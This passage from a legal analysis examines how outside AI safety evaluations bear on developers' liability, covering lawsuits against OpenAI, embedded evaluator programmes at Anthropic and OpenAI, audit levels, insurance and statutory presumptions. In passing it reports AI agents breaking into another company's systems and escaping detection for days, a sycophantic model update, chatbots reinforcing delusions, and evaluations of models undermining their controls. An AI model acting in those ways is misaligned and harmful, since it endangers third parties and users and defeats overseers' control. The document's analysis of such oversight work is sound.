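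OpenAI has also added evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health, which it describes in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Plaintiffs will ask why the company did not have these evaluations in 2024. Under *Ault*, they may be able to put that question to a jury in their design claims. OpenAI can answer that the method took time to develop, and that the company should not be worse off for developing it.

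### Federal suits over two shootings and a killing

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, and its case is part of JCCP 5431. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. Both estates blame ChatGPT for reinforcing his paranoid delusions.

State and federal judges may therefore consider the same model, conversations and tests under different rules of evidence. Jurors hearing the bank's design claim in state court might see an evaluation that OpenAI introduced after the deaths, while the federal judge might exclude it under Rule 407. The estates also face different causation problems. Adams never took part in the conversations, so nobody can accuse her of misusing the chatbot. OpenAI can argue that Soelberg was responsible for his own violence.

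In July 2026, another plaintiff sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT failed to refuse, interrupt or report the gunman's high-risk conversations, and that OpenAI had reduced its safety testing in the preceding days and months to release models faster.

The alleged reduction in testing helps the plaintiff only if it affected the version of ChatGPT that the gunman used. The plaintiff also has to identify a test that OpenAI dropped, such as one that simulated a user gradually revealing plans for a shooting, and show that it would probably have exposed the problem.

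Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting are suing OpenAI in federal court in California. In December 2026, Judge Corley ruled on public access to the shooter's chat logs, but she did not decide whether OpenAI had been careful.

### Safety claims as alleged deception

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI, in Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states also accuse it of moving from one release to the next with insufficient testing, despite warnings from whistleblowers, and cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs had sued in June, accusing OpenAI of misrepresentations under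 the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices.

The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they do not reflect eight independent investigations. The rulings could still differ, since each state's court will apply that state's own statute.

In a deception claim, unlike a negligence claim, the main issue is whether the developer's statements would mislead the people who relied on its product. Testing matters because it shows whether those statements were true. The state generally does not have to prove that a particular person was injured.

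Suppose Alder announces that independent experts tested its chatbot before release. The statement is accurate, but the experts tested only for biological weapons risks. A parent might reasonably think they had checked whether the chatbot was suitable for a child. A state could argue that Alder used a real evaluation to create a false impression. Alder would be safer if it named the risks the experts examined, published the poor results along with the good ones, and stated what nobody had tested.

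OpenAI can argue that a vague promise such as "we build for safety at every step" is puffery, meaning general praise that no reasonable customer would treat as a factual claim. The states will therefore want to find more specific statements that they can compare with the company's records.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* compares OpenAI's promise of "rigorous measurement" of risks with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too inclined to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI later admitted that it had no pre-release evaluation tracking sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

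In the same account of what went wrong, OpenAI wrote that some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway because other evaluations looked good and users in a trial had liked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and acknowledged that releasing it was the wrong decision. This is one of the clearest public examples of a developer setting aside its testers' concerns, although the testers were internal and their warning was imprecise. The update cannot explain Adam Raine's death, which happened two weeks before its release. Someone harmed while it was in use could rely on the testers' concerns more directly.

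Iowa has added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and the states cite OpenAI's admissions about that incident. In such claims the testing itself can be the source of the harm, so an outside evaluator that lets agents reach the internet could face similar accusations, as could the developer that hired it.

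### The suit to stop new models

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups seek an injunction rather than damages. They rely on a California statute that forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can obtain an injunction under the statute only if they show that the practice cost them money or property. The defendants are likely to dispute that the groups can show this, and to argue that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry.

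Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own statements about risk. The groups quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They also cite Anthropic's November 10 filing for its planned share offering, in which the company warned that a catastrophe could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Companies selling shares must disclose serious risks to investors, so Anthropic could not have left this risk out.

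The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of telling the public that its products were safe, while the nonprofits cite the companies' warnings as evidence that the companies knew their products were dangerous. An honest system card can help a developer answer the first accusation, but plaintiffs can quote it to support the second. Publishing the card is still likely to be the better choice, because a concealed finding can support both a deception claim and an argument for punitive damages.

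External testing could matter in this suit if the court ever considers the evidence. The nonprofits allege that the companies have no reliable way to control their models. A company could respond with evaluations showing that its safeguards work, and the nonprofits could point to incidents that happened despite such testing, including the July escape, which they allege OpenAI did not discover for days. But a judge deciding whether to stop future development would mainly want to know how dangerous the next models are, and proof that a company tested an earlier model carefully would not settle that.

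### The rulings so far

No case blaming a chatbot's developer for a death or physical injury seems to have reached a jury verdict or summary judgment yet. A judge grants summary judgment when the important facts are not in real dispute and one side is entitled to win without a trial. The known rulings in these cases concern whether claims can proceed, how courts should manage them and who may see the evidence.

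The closest ruling on a developer's care is *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted summary judgment to OpenAI.

One of Cason's reasons was that Walters could not prove negligence. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors and repeatedly warned users about them. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. Cason rejected the idea that releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes is negligent in itself.

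*Walters* shows that evidence of a developer's precautions can defeat a negligence claim, at least when the plaintiff does not answer it. This is somewhat encouraging for developers that keep good testing records. However, the evidence concerned training and warnings, not an outside evaluation, and the journalist had not believed the false statement. A bereaved family with a test showing that the safeguards failed a quarter of the time could contest the developer's evidence much more strongly. Cason's ruling does not bind other courts, and she had other reasons for ruling against Walters.

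### Why settlements delay an answer

A judge can rule on the value of an outside evaluation when deciding a motion for summary judgment, choosing what evidence jurors may see, or instructing them on the law, all of which come after discovery. Garcia settled her case before any of these stages produced a ruling on testing. Even a verdict might leave the question open, but an appellate ruling on the admission of an evaluator's report would give other courts much clearer guidance.

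Both sides have good reasons to settle before then. Settling spares the family years of litigation and the public reading of a child's private conversations, while the developer avoids the risk of punitive damages and keeps its internal messages out of a trial. If confidential documents stay sealed after a settlement, the next family may have to fight to obtain the same evaluation.

Settlements could also make the first published rulings unrepresentative. A developer has most reason to settle when it ignored its evaluator's written warning, and most reason to go to trial when it tested well and acted on the results. The first rulings may therefore come from cases with unusually good testing records, and lawyers could then overestimate how much a typical evaluation helps a developer's defense.

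JCCP 5431 makes it somewhat harder for a developer to postpone the question indefinitely. OpenAI could settle with the Raines and still face dozens of other plaintiffs who want the same records about GPT-4o. It could also settle with all of them at once, as Meta did with most of the states. The nonprofits are not asking for damages, so their suit would be harder to end with a payment, but a court could dismiss it without looking at an evaluation.

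## Current testing practice, contracts and insurance

To decide whether outside testing is an industry custom, a court would need to know how many developers use outside evaluators and for what. If Alder relied on its own evaluator's report, jurors would also need to know the terms on which the evaluator worked. Documents from 2026 describe the largest developers' practice in some detail, but they mostly concern catastrophic risks and contain little about harm to individual users.

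### Which developers use outside evaluators

Four of the largest developers took part in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. Later in the year, two of the four, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and one with METR a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research explained its part in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

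| Developer | Evaluator | Risk | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR (February–March) | AI agents inside the company running without permission | The strongest internal models, their unedited written reasoning and non-public company data |
| Anthropic | METR (from August) | AI speeding up AI research, and other risks from its models | Company laptops, offices and internal tools |
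| Anthropic | Accenture | Misaligned behaviour and weak safeguards | Comparable to an employee's, with details unsettled in September |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Models undermining their own alignment or the controls on them | Six people for four months, within agreed limits |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | On site for six weeks |

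METR lists Amazon among its past partners. System cards report other tests of individual models, such as the outside red-teaming of GPT-4o in 2024, so a lawyer trying to prove that external testing is customary would also review every developer's cards.

The family suing Birch could make a decent start with this list. It could add that Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, though a pledge shows only what companies intend to do. In September, Altman and Musk backed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to place outside auditors in the leading laboratories, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report.

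Birch's lawyers would also answer that opening a company to outside scrutiny is different from testing each model before its release. METR designed its February exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies were launching. Evaluators who work inside a company may well notice a problem before launch, but Birch could fairly say that this practice is newer and looser than pre-release testing.

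Written safety frameworks are more widespread. Twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded these frameworks on 65 criteria, partly because new laws increasingly rely on them. But a framework does not have to involve outsiders. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, the company's own staff typically do the testing in two stages. They first check whether the model has a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If it does, they test whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The frameworks therefore best support the claim that internal testing is customary.

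### The developers' own account of outside testing

The Forum's report on third-party assessments distinguishes three jobs that an outsider can do:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's work, by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or following its reasoning from the results to the conclusion.
- Robustness means testing the model with the outsider's own methods, including deliberate attempts to break the safeguards.
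- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, for instance in biology.

A developer could truthfully call any of these "external testing", but they would not prove the same thing in court. Bringing in an expert to supplement Alder's staff shows that Alder put effort into the test, but that expert has not checked Alder's conclusions. A reviewer who only reads Alder's documents may catch a bad inference but miss a way around the safeguards that an hour of using the chatbot would have exposed.

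Both sides could quote the Forum. Birch would cite its statements that few organisations can do rigorous assessments, that its members' aims and approaches differ, and that the practices it describes are not "prescribed standards". *Trimarco* requires a custom to be fairly well defined, and the developers' own association describes practices that don't meet that requirement.

The family would cite the Forum's list of ways to attack a model, which includes long conversations that gradually wear down its safety limits. The hypothetical chatbots have a similar weakness. The Forum was concerned with severe risks such as weapons, but the method is the same, and a developer could hardly call it obscure when its own association had already described it.

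The Forum recommends outside assessment "where appropriate". The Paris Call, an international declaration of November 2026, includes a promise of outside testing with the same qualification. The phrase lets a developer decide that its model did not need outside testing, so both documents are weak evidence that the industry considers such testing necessary.

On this evidence, a court could find that several leading developers customarily invite outside scrutiny of catastrophic risks. The family would find it much harder to prove that developers customarily have outsiders test consumer chatbots for harm to vulnerable users. It might do better to argue, as Hand did about radios, that a cheap and useful precaution can be necessary before the whole trade adopts it.

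### Who may publish, redact or delay

Developers used to have more control over what evaluators published. METR reports that earlier arrangements required it to submit certain evaluations to the company for review and approval. In the February exercise, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its own non-public information could appear in the public report. The companies could not approve or reject the public report, which METR sent them a week before publication as a courtesy.

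Any company could still withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement. It contested relatively few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

Because companies can withdraw silently, such a report names only those that chose to stay, so a favourable report is somewhat less impressive than it looks. The private reports could matter more in a lawsuit. If Alder had received one, the family could demand it in discovery and ask Alder's witnesses about anything the public version left out.

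Anthropic's October terms give METR more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators have. Six METR staff have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's consent, but Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed in advance and decides what falls within them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов's Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) lists customer data, privileged communications with lawyers and information about model architecture among the categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

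The category for lawyers' communications protects only the published report. If an evaluator has read a lawyer's memo on the developer's internal system, a plaintiff could argue that the developer gave up the privilege by showing the memo to an outsider. A developer that wants to keep the privilege should restrict the evaluator's access to such files from the start.

The first big test of these terms came on November 5, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

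The assessment covered the speed of research, where secrecy is especially valuable, so a report on a chatbot's safeguards might have much less redacted. An expert witness could do little with a conclusion without its evidence, but the redactions do not bind a court, so a plaintiff could ask for the full version under a protective order.

On the same day, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), having read both the public and private versions of the report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's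 central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible.

That difference in wording caused no injuries, but a similar one could hurt a developer in a product case. Suppose Alder writes in its system card that the safeguards "rarely" fail in long conversations, but writes in the private version it gives the evaluator that the failure rate may be as high as one in five. The evaluator would then be an independent witness to what Alder knew and chose not to publish.

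OpenAI's assessors work within scopes agreed in advance. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but also considers the access much more restrictive than promised. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a claim Mowshowitz considers plausible.

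Apollo Research negotiated a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and has already used it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo said that, as a result, it might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect this. Such a right is very useful to a plaintiff. If a developer told jurors that outsiders had found no serious problem, the plaintiff could answer with the evaluator's own statement that the developer had not given it adequate access. The right also protects an honest developer, because jurors have more reason to believe a clean result from an evaluator that was free to complain.

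### How much weight a test deserves

In January 2026 Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The levels differ as follows:

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
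|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice | Recommended as a starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a wider look at the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

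A plaintiff could cite the first recommendation as evidence that experts thought such audits feasible, and a developer could cite the last two rows against a claim that it should have done far more. But the levels are only a proposal and have no legal force. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have an interest in the demand for evaluations. Listed authors also may not agree with every claim.

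The scope of testing usually matters most. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms, including addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. The arrangements OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the autumn concentrate on other dangers, so they would do little to show due care in a case about self-harm.

The length of a test affects the weight of a clean result more than that of an adverse one. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The short time does not weaken those findings, but if the employee had found nothing, Anthropic could not have claimed much. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of research speed, by contrast, took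 the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks on a single question.

The version an evaluator tests may differ from the one customers use. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators sometimes want a model with limited safety training because it reveals the model's underlying capabilities. That is sensible for research on weapons, but if 30 of 100 conversations went wrong on such a version, the figure would overstate the danger to Alder's customers, who use the version with safeguards. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face also warned, in remarks reported by EconoTimes, that testing only a model may miss the effect of the software that turns it into an agent.

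Even a test of the right version goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that each audit state the conditions under which its conclusions remain valid. If Alder's evaluator had written that its results held only for the May 18 version, Alder could not honestly have relied on them after changing the chatbot's instructions on May 28. The condition would have been inconvenient for Alder's marketing, but its engineers would have known when to order a retest.

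External testers differ in how much access they get. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments use only public information and publicly available products. When a developer offers more access, it usually does so under a custom contract with undisclosed terms, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The family should therefore ask for the contract and its drafts along with the report. If a draft included self-harm tests that Alder then struck out, it might damage Alder more than a poor score would.

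A tester's independence is hard to measure, as METR shows. It accepts no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, and it took no payment for its work at Anthropic. But it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it assesses. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI laboratories.

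Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues from those ties that METR is not meaningfully independent, and that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it. The point about power is the strongest, since an evaluator that depends on a company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The claim that METR is not independent looks weaker after November, when METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold, though a defence lawyer would want several examples like that.

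How evaluators are paid also deserves scrutiny. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask what Accenture stood to lose by delivering bad news. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Adopting all of these voluntarily would make Alder's evaluator easier to defend on the witness stand. But Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

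Finally, a report has to arrive in time to affect the release. METR's review of the July 15 models appeared almost four months later. It could help a court judge how well Anthropic had assessed its own risks, but it could not have guided any decision in July. The Frontier Model Forum leaves the timing to developers and accepts tests on models that are already in use. METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, and the second took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make (METR, 2026). For Alder, a record of that kind, dated before launch, would be much better evidence of due care than a favourable report it had launched without waiting for.

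### Insurance

A liability policy may pay for a developer's legal defence and any compensation it owes, unless the policy excludes that type of harm. Insurers have asked governments to decide on exclusions for AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues urge officials to approve or reject those requests quickly. They also want governments that buy AI services to require explicit cover for AI-related harm, so that developers and their customers do not discover after an accident that a general policy excludes it.

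If Alder's insurer excluded chatbot injuries, Alder would pay for them itself, so a test that prevented one would save it the whole cost. If the insurer covered only developers with an outside audit, Alder would have an immediate reason to commission one, even if it thought a lawsuit unlikely. But it might then buy the cheapest audit the insurer would accept. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, among others, should pay for public reviews of the quality of audits and auditors. Such reviews would make it harder to satisfy an insurer with a poor audit.

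The insurer could also become a source of evidence. Alder's insurance application might describe its testing in more detail than its system card does. If Alder told the insurer about the model's failures in long conversations, it could hardly deny knowing about them. Leaving them out might give the insurer grounds to refuse to pay a claim.

Insurance has limits even for a developer that can buy it. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could cause more harm than the whole industry could cover. California also bars insurers from paying punitive damages, so a developer there would itself have to pay any awarded for ignoring a test finding.

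### Whether liability is a motive

There is little public evidence that developers commission outside tests, or avoid them, because of liability. The reasons they give are mostly about trust. Anthropic writes that it wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions, and the Frontier Model Forum emphasises that outside testing can increase confidence in safety claims and provide expertise that developers lack. Commercial pressure may also be a reason. IT之家 reports that Anthropic devoted much of an investor presentation to its safety measures while it prepared to sell shares.

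Some of the contract terms, most clearly Anthropic's right to redact privileged communications, show that lawyers had legal exposure in mind. That right is evidence of how the company limits the legal risk of an evaluation it has already decided to have, not of why it decided to have one. In announcing its work with Accenture, Anthropic also states that "The safety of our models remains our responsibility". A plaintiff could read that sentence to a jury if the company tried to blame an evaluator for missing a danger.

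If a company's announcement about testing doesn't mention lawsuits, that is weak evidence that liability didn't influence its decisions. A company has no reason to say publicly that it tests its models to impress juries, and even less reason to admit that it avoided a test for fear of the result. The frankest discussion would be in confidential advice from its lawyers, which plaintiffs can rarely obtain. Plaintiffs could more easily obtain an engineer's message asking whether the company really wants a certain risk tested "in writing", and that message would be better evidence of motive than any of these public statements.

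## Statutes and bills that give testing legal weight

A legislature can decide how much an outside evaluation counts in court. Suppose Alder's evaluator certifies that the company's chatbot meets a recognised standard for conversations about self-harm, and a deceased user's family then sues Alder. A statute could let the certificate count slightly in Alder's favour, protect the company completely from liability, or have an effect somewhere in between.

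| Rule | What the certificate does | How the family could still win | Existing or past example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | Jurors weigh it along with everything else | Persuade jurors that Alder was careless or the chatbot defective | Ohio's law on design defects |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court takes it as true that Alder is not liable, or that it took reasonable care | Disprove the presumption | Texas's law on products that meet federal standards |
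| Affirmative defence | Alder wins if it proves certain facts, even if the family proves its claim | Show that those facts are missing | Texas's AI law, in suits by the state |
| Safe harbor | The claim is barred | Prove an exception, such as fraud | Michigan's former law on approved drugs |

The labels "safe harbor", "affirmative defence" and "presumption" overlap. A defendant often has to plead a safe harbor as an affirmative defence, and Texas courts make the manufacturer prove that it qualifies for the presumption. The practical questions are what Alder has to prove and what the family may argue in response.

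### Why meeting a statute is usually a floor

Violating a safety statute can hurt a defendant in court more than complying with it helps. Under negligence per se, a violation can establish breach by itself. Hurwitz and Lu explain that the doctrine applies only if the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. The classic example is driving at night without lights.

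The violation also needs a logical connection to the carelessness. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a man practising medicine without a licence injured a patient, and the trial judge told jurors they could infer negligence from the missing licence. New York's highest court disagreed, because lacking a licence did not show that the treatment itself was careless. The family would have a similar problem if a statute required Alder to publish its test results and Alder published them late. A violation of a statute requiring Alder to test long conversations would help them much more.

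Complying with a statute does not by itself prove due care. Legislators write minimum rules for ordinary cases, and a particular defendant may know of a danger that the rules do not address. The federal vehicle safety statute, for example, describes its standards as minimums and provides that meeting them does not exempt a carmaker from common-law liability. If a statute required Alder to test 50-message conversations and Alder knew that its safeguards failed after 100 messages, passing the required test would be a weak defense.

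Federal law can also preempt, or displace, state tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked certain claims over medical devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's premarket approval. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a claim over a drug's label even though the agency had regulated that label. Hurwitz and Lu conclude that courts rarely infer preemption unless Congress has been clear, so an AI developer should not expect a federal testing rule to end lawsuits unless the rule includes a provision to that effect.

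### Michigan's shield for approved drugs

Until 1995, a drugmaker sued in Michigan could offer its compliance with government standards as evidence of due care. That year the legislature provided that a drugmaker was not liable if the FDA had approved the drug and the maker had kept to the approved formula and label. A plaintiff could overcome this protection by proving that the company had bribed an FDA official, or had intentionally withheld or misrepresented information that, if accurately reported, would have led the FDA to refuse or withdraw approval.

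Several people who had taken prescription diet drugs, including the combination fen-phen, sued the makers anyway. They argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally handed its power to a federal agency, and did not allege fraud or bribery. The Michigan Supreme Court majority rejected this argument in *Judith H Robards v Joyce E Kaferle MD* (2003), better known as *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham*, and called the statute "an absolute defense". It reasoned that the FDA decides for its own purposes whether drugs are safe and effective, and that Michigan's legislature had merely chosen what legal consequences would follow. The majority compared this to a statute that relies on official weights and measures.

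That reasoning would be harder to apply to an AI certificate. The majority accepted outside findings because they had significance independent of the statute. AI standards that a private body wrote specifically so that developers could earn immunity would have much less independent significance, and the majority noted that Michigan's legislature may not delegate its power to private associations. A state could reduce the problem by setting clear criteria and supervising the certifiers, but challengers would probably still raise it.

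Michigan's repeal of the shield took effect on February 13, 2024. The Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024), an analysis by nonpartisan staff, reports that under the shield, courts dismissed Michigan men's claims over Risperdal, an antipsychotic that had made some men grow breasts, while men in other states shared in a settlement worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It adds that the shield also prevented the state's attorney general from pursuing a $20 million claim that the maker of the painkiller Vioxx had defrauded Michigan's Medicaid programme.

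Defenders of the shield answered that the FDA's approval process is rigorous, and proposed replacing immunity with a rebuttable presumption. Supporters of repeal replied that the fraud exception did not work in practice, because intentional misrepresentation is so hard to prove, and that lawsuits reveal side effects the FDA did not know about when it approved a drug. Both replies are stronger for AI evaluations, which are much shorter and less standardised than clinical trials.

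### How plaintiffs get round a presumption in Texas

Texas gives manufacturers the kind of presumption that Michigan's defenders had suggested. Under section 82.008 of the state's Civil Practice and Remedies Code, a manufacturer is presumed not liable for a design that met mandatory federal safety standards, if those standards governed the risk that caused the harm. A plaintiff can rebut the presumption by proving either that the standards were inadequate to protect the public or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's judgement that they were adequate.

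Ben and Kristi Reavis used both. An SUV hit their 2002 Lexus from behind at 45 to 48 miles per hour while they were stopped in Dallas traffic. The front seats gave way, the parents slid backwards, and their heads struck their two small children, who suffered severe brain injuries. Toyota showed that the car met every federal standard for seats and belts.

The family's expert challenged the standard for seatback strength by showing the jury videos of a lawn chair and a banquet chair passing it. Toyota's seats exceeded the requirement by more than 600 percent, which suggested that carmakers also considered it weak. Toyota's expert agreed that the standard, which had hardly changed since 1967, had proved inadequate on its own.

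In the Texas Court of Appeals' *Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc. v. Reavis* (2021), Justice Nowell held that the family had done enough by discrediting one applicable standard. Toyota had argued that a plaintiff must discredit all of them. Nowell also accepted the family's evidence of misrepresentation, which was weaker. When two senators asked about collapsing seats in 2016, Toyota replied that it had a long and robust safety culture, although it had admitted in 2014 to misleading customers about unintended acceleration. The court upheld about $98.7 million in compensation and $95.2 million in punitive damages against Toyota Motor. According to the Dallas Appellate Blog's *Dallas Court Affirms 9-Figure Judgment Against Toyota* (2021), Justice Schenck dissented, partly because the alleged misrepresentations had nothing to do with seatbacks or seat belts.

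Three years later the state's highest court made the presumption considerably harder to rebut. Sarah Milburn was riding in the middle of the back row of a Honda Odyssey when a pickup truck hit it. Nobody had fastened her seat belt's detachable anchor, so her lap was unbelted. The crash left her quadriplegic. When her lawyers asked 53 people to put on the same belt, 50 did it wrong. A jury found the federal standard inadequate, and the trial judge ordered Honda to pay just under $26 million.

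In *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn* (2024), the Supreme Court of Texas reversed the judgment in an opinion by Justice Lehrmann. The federal standard expressly allowed this type of belt, and the regulator had weighed the risk of misuse before allowing it. Milburn's experts had shown why the belt was dangerous, but one of them had not read the standard. The court held that proving a defect does not prove that the standard is inadequate, because otherwise the presumption would add nothing. A plaintiff generally has to examine the factors the regulator considered, or show that later evidence or technology has made the standard outdated. The lawn chair evidence might still satisfy that test, given Toyota's concession and the standard's age, but a plaintiff could no longer rely only on competing expert testimony about the product.

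Oklahoma's statute is identical, and plaintiffs' lawyers are litigating it too. In a brief for a plaintiff suing Toyota, Gupta Wessler (2025) argued that a jury could find the federal standard inadequate and could separately find that Toyota had withheld relevant information. According to Lehrmann, nine other states have comparable presumptions, and only Kansas's statute also explains how to rebut one.

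None of these Texas rules protects Alder now, because its evaluator applied a voluntary standard and section 82.008 requires a mandatory federal one. But the cases indicate that if a legislature wrote a similar presumption for AI testing, the first dispute would be over whether the test covered the risk. In *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014), the Texas court refused the presumption to a carmaker whose airbag had failed to deploy, because the federal crash tests measured how well airbags worked once they had deployed. Similarly, a test that asks a chatbot single questions does not measure whether the chatbot's safeguards hold up over a long conversation.

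The second dispute would be over whether the standard was adequate. Milburn's experts could have read the regulator's published reasons. A private certifier may publish none, and a family cannot easily show that the certifier overlooked something without knowing what it considered. A legislature that wants the presumption to be rebuttable in practice should require certifiers to explain their standards publicly.

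### State AI laws

No state statute on frontier AI makes outside testing a defence to an injured person's lawsuit. Some require disclosures about testing, and a few have rewarded testing in lawsuits brought by the state.

| Law | What it provides on testing | Status in December 2026 | Who may sue under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophes; yearly outside audits | Vetoed in September 2024 | Attorney general |
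| California SB 53 | Disclosure of outside evaluators' role | In force since January 2026 | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework and transparency reports | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Attorney general |
| Texas TRAIGA | Defence for violations found through testing | In force since January 2026 | Attorney general |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Presumption of reasonable care; defence for violations found through testing and cured | Replaced before it took effect | Attorney general |

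California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, came closest to writing a testing duty into the law of negligence. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would have had to assess a model for such risks before releasing it and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. A court judging their care would have considered the quality of their safety plan and whether they had followed it.

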